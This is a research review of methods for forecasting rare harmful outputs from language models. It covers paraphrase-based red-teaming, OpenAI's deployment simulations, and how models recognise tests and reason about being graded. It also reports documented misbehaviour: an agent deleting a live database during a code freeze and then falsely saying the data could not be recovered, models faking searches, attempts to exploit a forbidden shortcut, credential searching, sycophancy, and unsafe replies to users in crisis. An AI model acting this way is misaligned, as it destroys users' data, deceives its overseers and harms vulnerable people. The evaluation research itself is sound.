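When each estimate takes little compute, testers can compare many versions of one request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases were not meant to get past the target models' safety training, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million when the question asked about "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes" and 28% when it asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

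The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so direct sampling is a useful check. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate.

| Model | Originals with a harmful answer | Worst paraphrases with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

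The effect is therefore real, but wording does not explain all of it, because some paraphrases are milder than the originals. One original asks for help with a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and its paraphrase leaves out the trick. The lowest estimates may also be too low. Phi-4's estimate for one request was $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too small to check by direct sampling and could mean that the sampler missed the most likely harmful answers.

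A low estimate for one wording thus says little about the next user who asks the same thing. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts will have an elicitation probability above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr\big[\max_{i\le n}\mu_i>\tau\big]=1-F(\tau)^n$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts at or below the threshold. If 1% of prompts are above it, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one. They randomly put 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in a test set and the rest in a simulated deployment, and the predictions were close.

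This was an easy test because the deployment prompts were almost certainly just new wordings of requests already in the test set. Each request had 25 paraphrases, which were split at random between the two sets. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the test set. To estimate probabilities for higher thresholds, a developer would have to extrapolate, as Jones and colleagues do.

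### Estimating without finding a failure

Earlier work on this problem used random prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a particular token would be a small model's most likely next token when the input was random. The models had one to four layers, and the tokens had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The models were small enough to check the estimates with over four billion inputs.

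"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling over inputs with a method that does not need to find an input that produces the rare token. This second method records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token even if no input in the sample did. Both methods gave more accurate estimates than direct sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

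Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that wants to estimate tail risks without finding an input that causes a failure. It argues that a search may be hopeless even when the risk can be estimated from the model's structure. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if 12 internal features are active together, and each is active on a tenth of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is one in a trillion, which a tester could calculate without ever seeing the failure. Wu and Hilton give an extreme case based on SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from its output to an input. If a model misbehaved only for certain outputs of this function, a search would almost certainly fail, but the probability would be easy to calculate.

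The weak point is the assumption that the 12 features are independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be 10%. A researcher from the centre's programme, replying to the question *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, calls Wu and Hilton's experiment a negative but inconclusive result for the approach.

Importance sampling's advantage also depends on how errors are scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because the search found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate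 when errors in either direction counted about equally, but recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, which is the scoring that suits a developer worried about a catastrophe.

According to *ARC progress update*, the centre has concentrated since 2025 on outperforming random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes one method, for simple layered networks, that tracks summary statistics of the values in each layer instead of running the network on examples. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation, and that its advantage was greater in the tails. However, these networks had random weights. Training creates dependencies between features that make such calculations difficult, so the method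 is still far from being usable on chatbots.

### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start with a less safe version of the target, but they blend it with the target instead of reweighting its answers. At each step, they average the two models' scores for every possible next token, with weight $\lambda$ on the target and $1-\lambda$ on the less safe version. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of $\lambda$ where compliance is common, then extrapolate to $\lambda=1$, which is the target itself.

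They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as $\lambda$ rises. This would happen, for example, if compliance depended on a single choice between two opening words, because the log odds would then be exactly linear in $\lambda$, and the odds and probability of a rare event are almost equal.

Suppose the blend complies 40% of the time at $\lambda=0.6$ and 4% at $\lambda=0.7$. Extrapolating the same tenfold drop for each further step of 0.1 gives a forecast of 0.004% at $\lambda=1$. If the second measurement were 8% instead, the forecast would be 0.064%, and if it were 2%, 0.00025%. Fitting more points reduces this sensitivity, but a small bend in the line could still cause a large error.

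Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. They took requests the model never complied with in 100 answers and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. The method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used a plain version without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The test measures only whether the method ranks requests correctly, so the method would have scored just as well if all its probabilities were ten times too high. A developer could use it to decide which prompts to examine but shouldn't yet rely on its probability estimates.

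### Reweighting what an attacker finds

Importance sampling requires the probability of each answer under both models, which developers can calculate for their own models but outsiders usually can't for a commercial one. Eshra and colleagues' method uses only prompts and replies. It keeps the prompts with the most severe answers, makes small random changes to them, and repeats this with higher thresholds. If a tenth of the current prompts pass at each of three thresholds and 30% of the last set reach the final one, the estimate is $0.1^3\times0.3$, or 0.03%. They used this method to measure runaway answer lengths in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations in some tests. However, these estimates apply to their artificial prompts, not to the answers to a single prompt.

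Angell and colleagues tested only fairly small open models giving single replies. For a conversation, a tester would also need a model of how users respond, and the weights would multiply over the turns. The method is sensitive to judges' errors too. In the earlier example with the good sampler, a harmless answer has a weight of about 2, so if the judge wrongly flagged one of 500 samples, the estimate would rise by 0.4 percentage points, to about 40 times the true value.

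The same reweighting works for prompts, and Wu and Hilton note that it can turn any search for failures into an estimator if the tester can calculate the ratios. If $d$ is the deployment distribution, $q$ the attacker's distribution and $H(x)$ the average harm from prompt $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}[H(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,H(x)\Big]$$

In the earlier example, one in 100,000 user questions was about being invisible, compared with 78% of the questions from Perez and colleagues' attacker. Each of the attacker's questions about invisibility therefore gets a weight of about 0.000013. This assumes that these questions are otherwise like users' questions about invisibility.

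An attacker that generates mostly one kind of question is a poor sampler because it almost never produces the others. A tester can fix this by drawing half of the test prompts from real use and half from the attacker. No prompt's weight can then exceed 2, so for rare failures the test needs at most about twice as many prompts as one that uses only real prompts. It needs far fewer if the attacker is good at finding the failures that matter.

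The harder problem is that nobody knows $d(x)$, the probability that a user will send a particular prompt. A developer could approximate it with a language model trained on past conversations, or sort prompts into categories and count how common each one is. The attacker can keep learning during the test as long as the tester records how likely the attacker was to write each prompt at the time. If the mix of users later changes but the tested model doesn't, the developer can reweight the old results without rerunning the test.

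## OpenAI's test of ordinary against adversarial prompts as predictors

A company with a popular chatbot has a large sample of the deployment distribution in its logs. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's logs to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against real conversations after release. They also made forecasts from prompts that had caused earlier models to fail. Comparing the two sets of forecasts provides the most direct evidence so far on which kind of test predicts failures in use.

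### Replaying old conversations

The method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of conversations with the previous model. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 to look up a train time, GPT-5.4 answers the same message. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for one kind of misbehaviour at a time, such as inventing the result of a search. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, and after release the same judge scores a sample of the new model's real replies.

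The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, from between August 2025 and March 2026. They covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concerned misleading behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

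The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

### The comparison with challenging prompts

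The competing forecasts came from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set whose results appear in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). These prompts also come from real conversations, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company built the set around cases its existing models handled badly. The set covers nine of the 20 categories.

To forecast the direction of change, the researchers checked whether the new model failed on more or fewer of these prompts than the old one. To forecast a rate, they used the three earlier models to fit a line for each category:

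$$\log q=a\log x+b$$

Here $x$ is the failure rate on the challenging prompts and $q$ is the failure rate in real use. Fitting two parameters to three points makes the result very sensitive to noise.

| Result | Deployment simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, leaving out extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
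| Right direction, all changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Right direction, GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| More accurate rate, GPT-5.4 only | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The first row gives the main result, pooled across three releases. The simulation was right in 92% of the 13 cases, and the challenging prompts were right in 54%. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those five concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so that method predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong answer.

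The extremism part of the test set may be too small. Later scores for extremism in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are 92.5%, 96.2% and 98.1%, which would all fit a set of 53 prompts. The simulation also predicted extremism rates of only 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000 replies from samples of around 200,000, so each forecast of whether the rate would rise or fall depended on a difference of about one flagged reply.

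For GPT-5.4, the two methods predicted the direction of changes equally well overall. The simulation correctly predicted all four large changes, while the challenging prompts correctly predicted two of them but did better on the small ones.

The simulation's advantage in predicting rates came almost entirely from three categories. Non-violent wrongdoing is the clearest example. The real rate was 11.4 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation predicted 12.0. GPT-5.4 had passed every challenging prompt in this category, so the fitted line predicted only 0.7. The challenging prompts gave the better forecast for harassment, where the real rate was 63.4. They predicted 47.6, and the simulation predicted 36.5.

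The researchers tested whether the overall difference in rate error could be due to chance by swapping the two methods' errors in every combination of the nine categories. Only 24 of the 512 combinations favoured the simulation as much as the real results did, which gives a p-value of 0.047. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts made in March and 0.006 for those made in April. It rose again when they corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse. They found the mistake after seeing the results, so they don't treat the final figure as confirming their hypothesis.

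### A tougher rival: assume nothing changes

A developer could also skip testing and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. Deployment simulation had a smaller error than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was slightly larger (p = 0.66).

The simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change was badly wrong, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be. Even with a similar average error, though, the simulation could be useful because it can warn developers of a change, which a forecast of no change can never do.

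The average also depends heavily on the scoring rule. For a rare behaviour with a real rate of $\theta$ and a forecast of $p$, the rule penalises the forecast by approximately

$$\theta\ln\frac{\theta}{p}-\theta+p$$

For a given ratio between $\theta$ and $p$, the penalty is proportional to $\theta$, so common misbehaviour dominates the average. The simulation's forecasts were 3.5 times too low for extremism and 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts. But fabricated facts were about 70 times as common, so the penalty for the second error was about 40 times as large. Without that one category, the simulation would have had the smaller average error. Without "lying about tools", which it forecast very well, its disadvantage would have been larger. OpenAI has since said that its judge for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

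#### The calculator error

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. GPT-5.2 had done this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2. The forecast was 21 times too low and in the wrong direction, whereas assuming no change would have been about three times too low.

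To find the cause, Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own period of use. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prompts sent to GPT-5.2, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares the same model on the same kind of traffic, so it isolates differences between the simulation and the real service. The second isolates changes in what users ask. Most of the largest errors came from the first ratio. If the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

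This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. The researchers think the main problem was generating replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. But user behavior also matters. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the standing instructions may explain some of that. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations.

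Across all three releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure is easy to overrate, because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, and a forecast based only on which categories are common would also correlate well.

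There have been few chances to repeat the blind test. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with a warning about "sometimes significant biases", but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't check them fairly. In its July forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the two methods pointed to different risks. On the challenging prompts, the share of acceptable replies fell from 80% to 71% for gore and barely changed for sexual content. The simulation predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and no significant change in gore.

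### Why known failures make a poor sample

The first explanation for the weaker forecasts is selection. Suppose an old model gives 100 harmful replies per million messages, and its developer turns the 100 messages that led to them into a test. The new model answers 60 of these safely but fails on 120 other messages that the old model had answered safely. Failures on the test fall by 60%, while the rate of harmful replies in use rises from 100 to 160 per million.

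A message that draws a bad reply only once in 100 tries can also enter the set by chance, and the next model will probably pass it even if that model is no safer.

The results were similar for help with violent crime. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.9% of the challenging prompts in that category, up from 2.1% for GPT-5.2. But in real use, the rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000, which is the rate the simulation predicted.

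Reweighting can't fully repair such a test, because messages that never caused a failure could not enter the set. The test therefore misses new kinds of failure on previously harmless messages. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated review of simulated replies would have caught it before release.

A few odd cases can also distort results from a small set of difficult prompts. GPT-5.5's score for avoiding hateful content appeared to drop from 94% to 87%, but OpenAI found that the failures came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

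### Tests that models recognise

The second explanation is that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. According to OpenAI, this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues used three measures of how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise different tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

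| Conversations | Called a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

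The first column measures whether the model can recognise a test, not whether it thinks about being tested unprompted. The model identified nearly all the AIME questions as tests, mostly from obvious features such as their exam format, but rarely reasoned about grading while solving them. Metagaming is more worrying in the tests for scheming and cheating. A monitor that read the model's reasoning in those tests judged that metagaming substantially influenced the model's decisions, though this doesn't prove cause and effect.

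These figures can't explain the result of 12 against 7, because the researchers didn't measure test awareness on the challenging prompts. Those prompts came from real conversations, and OpenAI says its tests of this type don't have the problem. Selection and the small size of the set are therefore better explanations. The objection that models can recognise a test applies more strongly to automated attackers, which often invent whole scenarios.

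OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

Simulated conversations can also make a model suspicious when it works as an agent, running commands and editing files. The tester can't run an unreleased model on live systems, so another language model has to invent the results of its actions. To make these results realistic, Williams and colleagues gave the simulator a copy of the original code, the earlier model's session and examples of real tool results. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated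 one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

With GPT-6 Astra, the simulation was less convincing. The judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time, and the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original ones. The original sessions came from several models, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. Rates of metagaming were almost the same in simulated and real sessions. Someone replying to Williams and colleagues' online summary wrote that tool errors and other surprises can also make a model suspect a test in real use.

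The same system card also shows how much results from a trap can differ from results on ordinary work. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, Astra's flags for serious misbehaviour were only about half of Sol's, 34 compared with 73, and its flags for searching for passwords and other credentials were more common. The trap results correctly indicated that Astra would misbehave less overall, but its zero would have been a far too optimistic forecast for everyday coding.

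### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection in which Schwarzer and Niekum found their toxic prompts. People contributed these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older models. Forecasts from WildChat for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent logs. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance, but not by much.

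Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, even though no model behaved that way when people wrote the prompts. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles a long coding session.

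Some of the judge's verdicts depend on the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misleading behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger effect for one category, concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

OpenAI also compared WildChat, a sample of everyday chat, with Petri, Anthropic's automated attacker, which looked for serious deception. The researchers ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it judged misaligned in the replies. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

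One possible reason for the agreement is that models that behave well in ordinary conversations also resist pressure in extreme ones. Another is that Petri's average scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, and serious deception is too rare to affect the ranking. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. Both measures also show a similar trend over time, so release dates may account for some of the agreement. If Petri's averages do mostly reflect ordinary faults, that is a reason to report an attacker's worst findings separately, since an average would hide them.

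### What the comparison settles

The evidence supports using a random sample of real prompts to forecast common misbehaviour. When rates change a lot, such a sample appears to predict them better than a small set of known failures does, but the evidence for this comes from few independent examples and only one blind test. It doesn't show that the simulation is accurate enough to be the only basis for approving a release. A developer who relied on the GPT-5.4 forecast would have expected calculator hacking to almost disappear.

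The test also doesn't show which objective an attacker should maximise. The challenging prompts are a fixed list, and the forecasts used the average failure rate on that list. Nobody trained an attacker on mean harm, the best of several tries or CVaR and compared its findings with real use. OpenAI's system cards include a worst-of-$n$ score for attackers that adapt over a conversation, but Williams and colleagues didn't test whether it predicts anything after release. A tail forecast like Anthropic's, applied to the same logs, would have been a fairer comparison than an average over old failures.

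The test compares flagged replies before and after release using the same judge, which hides the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 in both periods, the forecast could be perfect while mostly predicting false alarms. Each flagged reply in a category also counts the same, however serious it is. The researchers didn't check whether users came to harm, so the test can't show whether the method would predict incidents.

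The conversations exclude temporary chats, business accounts, file attachments and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Someone planning a crime might well choose one of those settings. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user and a new model would influence each other over a long conversation. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for misbehaviour that a judge could see in a single reply.

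### Failures rarer than the sample

OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Even a million simulated conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. The review of GPT-5.4's real conversations had a similar limit. It found no new kind of misbehaviour among about 700,000, and the researchers concluded that no new kind was more common than about one in 35,000. That conclusion assumes the review would catch anything that appeared at least ten times.

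For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which means dividing conversations into groups, testing the risky groups more heavily and then correcting for it. If group $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of real traffic and $k_s$ of the $n_s$ replies tested in that group are failures, the estimated overall rate is

$$\hat r=\sum_s w_s\,\frac{k_s}{n_s}$$

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, always within a risky group that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Within that group, the rate is one in 10,000. A developer who tests 500,000 conversations from the group will see about 50 failures, enough to estimate the group's rate to within about 14%. Multiplying that estimate by 0.1% gives the overall rate.

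To find half a million such conversations, the developer would have to know which group was risky and search through 500 million conversations. If the developer also tested 500,000 conversations from the other 99.9% of traffic and found no failures, the failure rate there could still be as high as six in a million, 60 times the rate the test was meant to measure. The method therefore estimates the failure rate precisely in traffic the developer already suspects, but sets only a loose upper limit on the rate elsewhere.

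It also can't help with risks from new abilities. If a model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, old conversations may contain no requests that would trigger the new failures, however the developer samples them. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing other tests for rare, severe failures, including the adversarial tests that predicted ordinary misbehaviour less well.

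## Four documented incidents and the objectives that might have flagged them

A judge may flag harmless replies and miss harmful ones. Documented incidents, meaning failures that hurt someone or forced a correction, are closer than flagged replies to what developers want to prevent. Four incidents from 2025 differ widely in frequency and severity: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, long ChatGPT conversations with people in crisis, an agent that deleted a customer's database, and a chatbot that praised Hitler after a change to its instructions.

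The basic events are on record, although OpenAI disputes the main claims in the lawsuits against it. We can only infer whether a different objective would have caught any of the failures in advance.

### The flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the model's system prompt. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

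In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that its automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and that the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no test scored sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

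The A/B test that helped clear the update for release was an average-case measure, since it relied on aggregate figures such as the balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These figures measured user approval rather than harm. Flattery tends to raise approval, so sycophancy could make the update look better. Training had also used these ratings as an extra reward, which OpenAI believes weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check.

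An average of sycophancy scores over ordinary conversations would probably have caught the change. OpenAI gave no failure rate, but if flattering replies rose from 5% to 10%, a tester with about 430 conversations from each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the worst outputs would be much less useful, because the older version presumably also gave an absurdly flattering reply once in a few thousand. With a yes-or-no judge, CVaR at α = 1% would be 1 for both versions, since more than 1% of each version's replies would fail.

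All of these calculations need a judge that scores sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process didn't have one. It has since added such tests.

How much weight OpenAI should have given its expert testers' unease depends on how often they felt the same about updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it may have the records to check. It now says it will block a launch on signals like these even when the A/B results are good, which will presumably delay some harmless updates too.

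### Long conversations with people in crisis

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16 when he took his own life that April. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as a confidant. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress.

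OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it.

Both sides could be right about the replies, because a conversation with a hundred good replies and a few dangerous ones has low average harm and a very high maximum. Good replies don't cancel a dangerous one when the user is in crisis, so average harm is a poor measure of such a conversation.

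Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, alleges in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness. In a later case, a Lebanese father alleges that philosophical conversations with the chatbot contributed to his 15-year-old son's suicide in April 2026.

#### What the tests covered

The Raines' lawyers base part of their case on OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). They say GPT-4o scored 100% for safe handling of self-harm instructions on an older test with single prompts, but 73.5% on a newer test with multi-turn conversations, and they attribute the gap to the longer conversations. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI also designed the newer test to be harder, so the scores don't isolate the effect of extra turns.

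OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safety training.

A perfect score on the older test makes the mean, CVaR and worst output all zero, so a tester would have gained nothing by switching between them. On the newer test, 26.5% of replies failed, so the mean is 0.265, and CVaR at α = 1% and the worst output are both 1. Any of these should have caused concern. Here the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of objective. OpenAI published the newer scores in August 2025, four months after Adam's death.

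Long conversations carry more risk even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, whatever came before. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is 3% over 30 turns, the limit for conversations in Petri. Over 300 turns it is 26%, and the Raines' lawyers allege that Adam sent more than 300 messages in a single day. An attacker that always stops at 30 turns would expose little of this risk and would miss any safeguards that fail later.

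OpenAI's judges check replies against the company's own policies, which the Raines' lawyers allege had become too permissive. The lawyers cite a rule that the model should not "change or quit the conversation" when a user raises mental health. If they are right, a reply could follow the policy, pass the judge and still do harm, and combining the judge's scores differently would not reveal the problem.

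#### How common such conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many people might be at risk.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

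For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's first statement about the flattering update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, 0.15% of whom would be 750,000 people.

These estimates show how many people may have been in distress, but not how often ChatGPT answered them badly. OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, but did not give the rates before and after, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

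Even the share of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania is hard to measure. Suppose the true share is one in 10,000, and a detector finds every such message but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 11 messages in every 10,000, so the estimate would be about 11 times the true rate. OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly alter its figures. The replies are also difficult to judge. Clinicians who rated them agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

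With yes-or-no scores, an average over all messages would give these failures little weight. Even if ChatGPT had mishandled every message with signs of psychosis or mania, those failures would have made up only one message in 10,000. A tail measure over users seems better suited. The 0.1% of users with the worst results could all be people in danger, since 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning. But the judge would have to grade severity and consider everything a user had discussed.

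OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks harmless by itself. A judge that reads the conversations separately might pass both. OpenAI addresses this by carrying short safety notes from one conversation to the next, which it says improved safe responses by 39% in its tests of suicide and self-harm cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a rise from 40% to 56% and one from 70% to 97% would both be improvements of about 39%.

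OpenAI knew in August 2025 that it lacked good tests for emotional dependency and mental distress, which the GPT-5 system card described as important, apparently rare and hard to measure. Two months later, the company ran a new mental-health test on the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT had been using in August, and only 27.3% of the replies passed (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). As with OpenAI's other challenging prompts, the result doesn't measure how often the model fails in real use, but a plain average over relevant conversations would still have been alarming.

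OpenAI has since moved closer to automated adversarial testing. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, it added tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card.

### One deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from a customer's description. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data.

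Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. In his response, he described repairs but gave no results from tests before release. One deletion also provides almost no information about the failure rate, which depends on how many sessions ended without a deletion.

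If the agent did this as rarely as model B fails, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would almost certainly miss it. A search for the single worst action looks more promising. An attacker could give the agent full access, declare a freeze, introduce a confusing error, and repeat this with thousands of variations. The test would need a realistic copy of a database. It would also need a judge that checks the data itself, because an agent can write a reassuring message after deleting everything.

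One example of this failure is enough to justify removing the agent's access to the live database, because without that access the agent can't delete it. The engineers would need to know how often the failure occurs only if they wanted to leave the access in place.

### An instruction changed after testing

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later. The company blamed an update to the code around the bot and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The update was live for 16 hours and brought in old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

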